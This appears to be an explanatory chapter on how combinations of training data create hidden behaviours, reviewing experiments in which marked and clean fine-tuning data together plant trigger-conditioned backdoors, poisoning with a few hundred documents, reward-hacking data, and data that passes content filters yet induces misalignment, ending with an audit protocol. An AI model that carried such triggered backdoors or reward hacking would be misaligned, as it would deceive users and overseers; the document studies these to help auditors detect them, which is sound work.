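In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues told a copy of the language model Qwen3-8B to respond only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only plain lists of integers, so these marked examples contain no German words. The same model wrote the clean examples without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. They then fine-tuned the original model on different mixtures of the two and asked it everyday questions.

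A model trained only on 5,000 marked examples never answered in German. With 100,000 clean examples added, it answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not. A model trained only on 30,000 clean examples also never answered in German. If 100,000 clean examples alone would also produce no German answers, the interaction is 72.0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 72.0 percentage points, the entire effect.

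As with the complementary pair in the earlier table, leave-one-out effects and Shapley values would both be as large for the harmless lists as for the marked ones.

Clarke and colleagues also varied the share of marked examples in a training set of 30,000. The rate was 0% when none or all of the examples were marked, but it reached 58.7% when 30% were marked. If effects added, the rate would follow a straight line between the two ends and stay at 0%. In a second set of runs, the rate was 36.7% with 30% marked and peaked with 35% marked, so the height and position of the peak are uncertain.

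The extra training steps that come with more data do not explain the result. Training on the 5,000 marked examples for 8,210 steps, as many as the largest mixture took, still gave 0%. Training on 100,000 marked examples without clean ones gave at most 4.0%.

The German rate was 0% when unrelated general instructions and answers replaced all the clean lists. In one mixture, replacing half of the clean lists with such data lowered the rate from 33.6% to 28.4% when the original model had written the answers, and to 10.4% when the answers came from the instruction dataset. Removing the names from every example gave 0% in all nine settings tested, so the effect depends on some feature that distinguishes the marked examples from the clean ones.

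### Bird names, reward hacking and digits

Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in three other experiments. The table gives the language-model results for Qwen3-8B.

| Behaviour | Marked data alone | With clean data | With clean data, no trigger in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Adopting a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% | At most 6.1% |
| Giving misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
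| Classifying other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | At most 0.3% |

In the bird-name experiment, 600 marked examples used outdated names from an 1838 book, and 20,000 clean examples used names from the same book that are still in use. The names came directly from the book, so the effect does not depend on hidden patterns in a model's output. The persona rates are probably too high because the language model that judged the answers was lenient. A person checked 220 answers from a second model, all of which the judge had counted as positive, and found a coherent persona in only 55.5%.

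The reward-hacking experiment used answers that exploit a task's grading criterion instead of doing the task well, under a system prompt that asked the model only to pass the grading script. This technique, inoculation prompting, is meant to tie the unwanted behaviour to the request so that it does not spread. Every training set had 970 examples, so the number of steps was constant. Misalignment under that prompt was higher with 194 marked examples and 776 clean ones than with 970 marked examples. This effect is much smaller than the others, and the untrained model already had a misalignment rate of 4.3%. When mathematics word problems replaced the clean examples, the rate was 6.0%, no higher than with marked data alone.

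The digit classifier learned from images of 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and were wrongly labelled 7. The test added the patch to images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which never had it in training. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised the error rate on this test to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 extra images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered it to 6.2%. All runs had the same number of training steps.

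Clean data had a different role on the digits 0 to 4 themselves, where it confined the wrong answer, 7, to images with the patch. The marked images alone made the network answer 7 almost every time with the patch and 83.5% of the time without it. Likewise, a dataset of risky financial advice made Qwen3-8B misaligned without any clean data, and adding general instruction data confined the misalignment to prompts with the trigger. Testing each dataset alone would have revealed the problem with the financial advice but not with the number lists.

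### A regression with two possible causes

Clarke and colleagues offer an explanation based on ridge regression. Each marked example has two features that could account for the trait: the task, such as continuing a list, and the trigger, such as the name Michael. Let θ be the strength of the trait in the marked data, and let b_task and b_trig be the amounts that the fit attributes to each feature. Leaving out noise, the fit minimises

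n_p(θ − b_task − b_trig)² + q n_c b_task² + a b_task² + c b_trig²

The first term is the error on the n_p marked examples. The second is the error on the n_c clean examples, which contain the task but not the trait. The variable q measures how closely their task matches that of the marked examples, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The last two terms are the ridge penalty. The constant a is much smaller than c because a network presumably represents the whole task more strongly than one name, so a smaller change in the task's coefficient is enough.

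At the minimum, both (a + q n_c)b_task and c b_trig equal n_p times the part of θ that remains unexplained. Solving for L, the share of the trait attributed to the trigger, gives

L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

Everyday questions can contain the trigger without the task, so L is also the share of the trait that appears when someone mentions Michael in conversation. The table uses Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of a = 50, c = 1,500 and q = 1.

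| Marked examples n_p | Clean examples n_c | c/n_p | c/(a + q n_c) | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.30 | 30 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.015 | 30 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.30 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.30 | 0.015 | 0.76 |

With 5,000 marked examples alone, the fit attributes 96% of the trait to the task and 3% to the name. Adding clean examples shifts the credit to the name, because each one is evidence that the task does not cause the trait. Geneticists have the same problem with two variants that always occur together, and chromosomes that carry only one of them help to separate their effects. Unrelated data have q = 0 and leave L at 0.03, which agrees with the German result for general instructions.

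Measurements inside two of the models support this account. Clarke and colleagues measured how far training had moved each model's activations in the direction associated with answering in German. After training on 100,000 marked examples alone, the shift was 100 units for prompts with Michael and 51 for prompts with other names. After training on 5,000 marked and 100,000 clean examples, the shift was 600 for Michael and about 30 for other names. There was therefore a small effect despite the 0% rate, but a floor on the outcome scale does not fully explain the interaction.

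Several results do not fit the formula:

- **Large amounts of marked data.** The formula gives about 0.03 for any number of marked examples without clean ones. But a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, reached an average peak of 26% German answers with 50,000 marked examples alone, and 100% with 200,000.
- **More of both kinds.** When a misaligned model wrote the number lists, 4,743 marked and 95,257 clean examples gave a misalignment rate of 70%, while 150,000 of each gave 26%. With the constants above, L would rise from 0.75 to 0.98.
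- **The best mixture.** If q = 1, L peaks when half of the data are marked, whereas the German rate peaked at about a third.
- **Batches and optimisers.** With 500 marked examples, adding clean data lowered the German rate once the average batch held fewer than one marked example. The result also depended on the optimiser, and the formula includes neither.

Clarke and colleagues treat the formula as a simplified hypothesis. In their language-model experiments, they fine-tuned two small models, mostly by training a small set of added weights, and did not study pretraining.

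### Facts that a model has to combine

Separate facts can complement each other more simply. Suppose one document says that Russ is married to Hay, and another says that Hay was born in Showing, an invented town. A model needs both facts to work out where Russ's spouse was born, so in theory the outcome is a single product, z₁z₂, but in practice having both is often not enough.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four language models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts like these. When the two facts were in separate documents, the models recalled each one and could combine them if they wrote out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. The same pair of documents can therefore be strongly complementary when the model writes out its reasoning and have no interaction when it answers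 immediately. An audit should normally let the model write out its reasoning, since most users will.

Whether a model can combine facts also depends on where they appear in its training data. Balesni and colleagues found that a model could combine two new facts without written steps if both had been in the same training document. In another test, the second fact was one that Llama 3 8B could have learned in pretraining, such as who created a programming language. The model answered about 20% of the combined questions without written steps, although it knew only about 65% of the second facts.

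Whether a model can combine two facts may depend on a third kind of training data. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models answered 97% of questions about single facts but only about 1% of questions that combined two. Adding text about two-step relationships, such as the birthday of someone's friend, raised accuracy to as much as 76% for people covered by that text, but accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% for everyone else. The models seem to have learned associations about particular people instead of a general skill. Every model was also trained on the single facts, so the experiment does not show whether all three kinds of data were necessary.

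Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a similar limit in a transformer trained on symbolic facts. The model could combine two facts only if the second had served as a second step in other training examples. The lower layers identified the intermediate entity, so the upper layers had to look up the second fact. But if that fact had appeared in training only on its own, the lower layers had always looked it up, and the upper layers had learned only to output the answer. Passing the data through the same layers twice largely solved the problem.

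*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, a model can combine A → B with B → C only if the training data also include B → B. The B → B example contains no new fact, so a filter based on content could easily discard it. But the model needs all three examples, so this is a three-way interaction.

Larger models do better, but still combine facts unreliably without written steps. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models on real facts that each model knew. The models combined two facts from memory 37% to 64% of the time, compared with 100% when the prompt contained the facts. For chains of four or more facts from memory, accuracy was at most 12%. Some successes might come from related facts that appeared together in pretraining.

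### Two results that can look like interactions

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on web text containing a small number of poisoned documents meant to teach them to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference.

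If the poisoned documents have about the same effect however much clean data surrounds them, their interaction with any extra clean data is close to zero, so the fact that a few of them work in a large dataset is not evidence of such an interaction. The poisoned documents show more sign of interacting with each other. In the pretraining runs, 250 of them raised the measure of gibberish by more than 200, so if effects added, 100 would raise it by more than 80. That is well above the 50 that Souly and colleagues counted as success, yet 100 documents failed.

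These results are compatible with those of Clarke and colleagues. Souly and colleagues did not test poisoned data without contrast. In fine-tuning, for each poisoned example, they always included one refusal of a harmful request that lacked the trigger. The regression formula also predicts that clean data stop mattering once there are enough of them, because L approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples.

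The other result concerns data that are appropriate in one context but cause harm in another. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on 1,000 examples from settings where selecting by sex is normal, such as animal breeding. On questions about gender equality among people, the misalignment rate rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. The rate also rose in similar experiments on privacy and physical safety.

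Training on this dataset alone was enough to cause the harm, so the harm need not come from a combination, even though each example passes a content filter. The filter failed because it evaluated each answer in its original context, while the damage appeared in a different one. Broad alignment tests also mostly missed it. In a control with Dolly, an existing instruction dataset, training on 391 examples that involved choosing between options increased unfair answers about groups of people more than training on 391 random examples did. This makes it less likely that fine-tuning in general was responsible.

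Bakman and colleagues also added safety data. Up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably reduce the privacy problem, but 50 appropriate answers to privacy questions brought the rate back to its original level. This does not establish an interaction either, because the 50 examples might have an opposite effect of their own. That effect would be hard to see in the original model, where the rate was already close to zero.

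### Testing the parts and the mixture

An audit can distinguish these cases by training on four versions of the data, each with several seeds:

1. **The suspect part alone.** Train once for the usual number of passes through the data and once for as many steps as the full mixture takes.
2. **The rest alone.** Leave out the suspect part.
3. **The mixture.** Use all the data in their real proportions.
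4. **The mixture with matched replacements.** Replace the suspect part with the same number of trusted examples, matched for task, format and length but without the suspicious feature.

If training the starting model on the suspect part alone does not change the chosen outcome, that part has no detectable effect of its own. If training on the rest alone does not change the outcome, the rest cannot be the sole cause of a change seen with the mixture. Comparing the mixture with the rest alone shows whether adding the suspect part changes the outcome, but the change could come from the difference in the amount of data or the number of training steps. Comparing the mixture with the matched replacements rules out both of those explanations.

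The first three conditions and the baseline also give an estimate of the interaction between the suspect part and the rest. The baseline needs no new training, so it adds no seed noise. With r runs in each of the three conditions, the variance of the estimate is 3σ²/r instead of 4σ²/r.

The table shows some possible results for a behaviour that the starting model never shows.

| Suspect part alone | Rest alone | Mixture | Matched replacements | Likely explanation |
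|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 70% | 0% | The suspect part and the rest act together |
| 40% | 0% | 40% | 0% | The suspect part acts by itself |
| 0% | 40% | 40% | 40% | The rest is responsible |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | Either part is enough |
| 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | The cause is something the replacements share with the suspect part, such as the task or the extra training |

The German number lists would match the first row, and the animal-breeding examples could match the second. For the number lists, replacing the rest of the data with unrelated examples can show whether the effect depends on similar clean examples.

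The test questions matter as much as the training sets. The German backdoor appeared only when the prompt contained the name Michael, so an audit should ask the same questions with and without the names, system prompts and formats that are common in the suspect data. The prompt may not need to match the trigger exactly. In the reward-hacking experiment, a system prompt that only resembled the trigger raised misalignment to 9.5%, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model. The results of Bakman and colleagues are a reason to include questions from other contexts where the same behaviour would be wrong.

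A scaled-down audit can miss the problem even if it keeps the same proportions. Clarke and colleagues found that the same share of marked examples could produce a high rate of German when the training set was large and none when it was small. With 100,000 clean examples, 500 marked examples had an effect and 400 did not.

The auditor also needs a suspect part of the data to test. When there is no obvious candidate, the methods for searching among groups of data can suggest some. Removing templates or tags that reveal an example's source might also prevent a model from using them as triggers, but Clarke and colleagues have not tested this. A company that sells or shares a dataset cannot run the whole audit because it does not know what data its customers will add, so the customers have to test the mixture.
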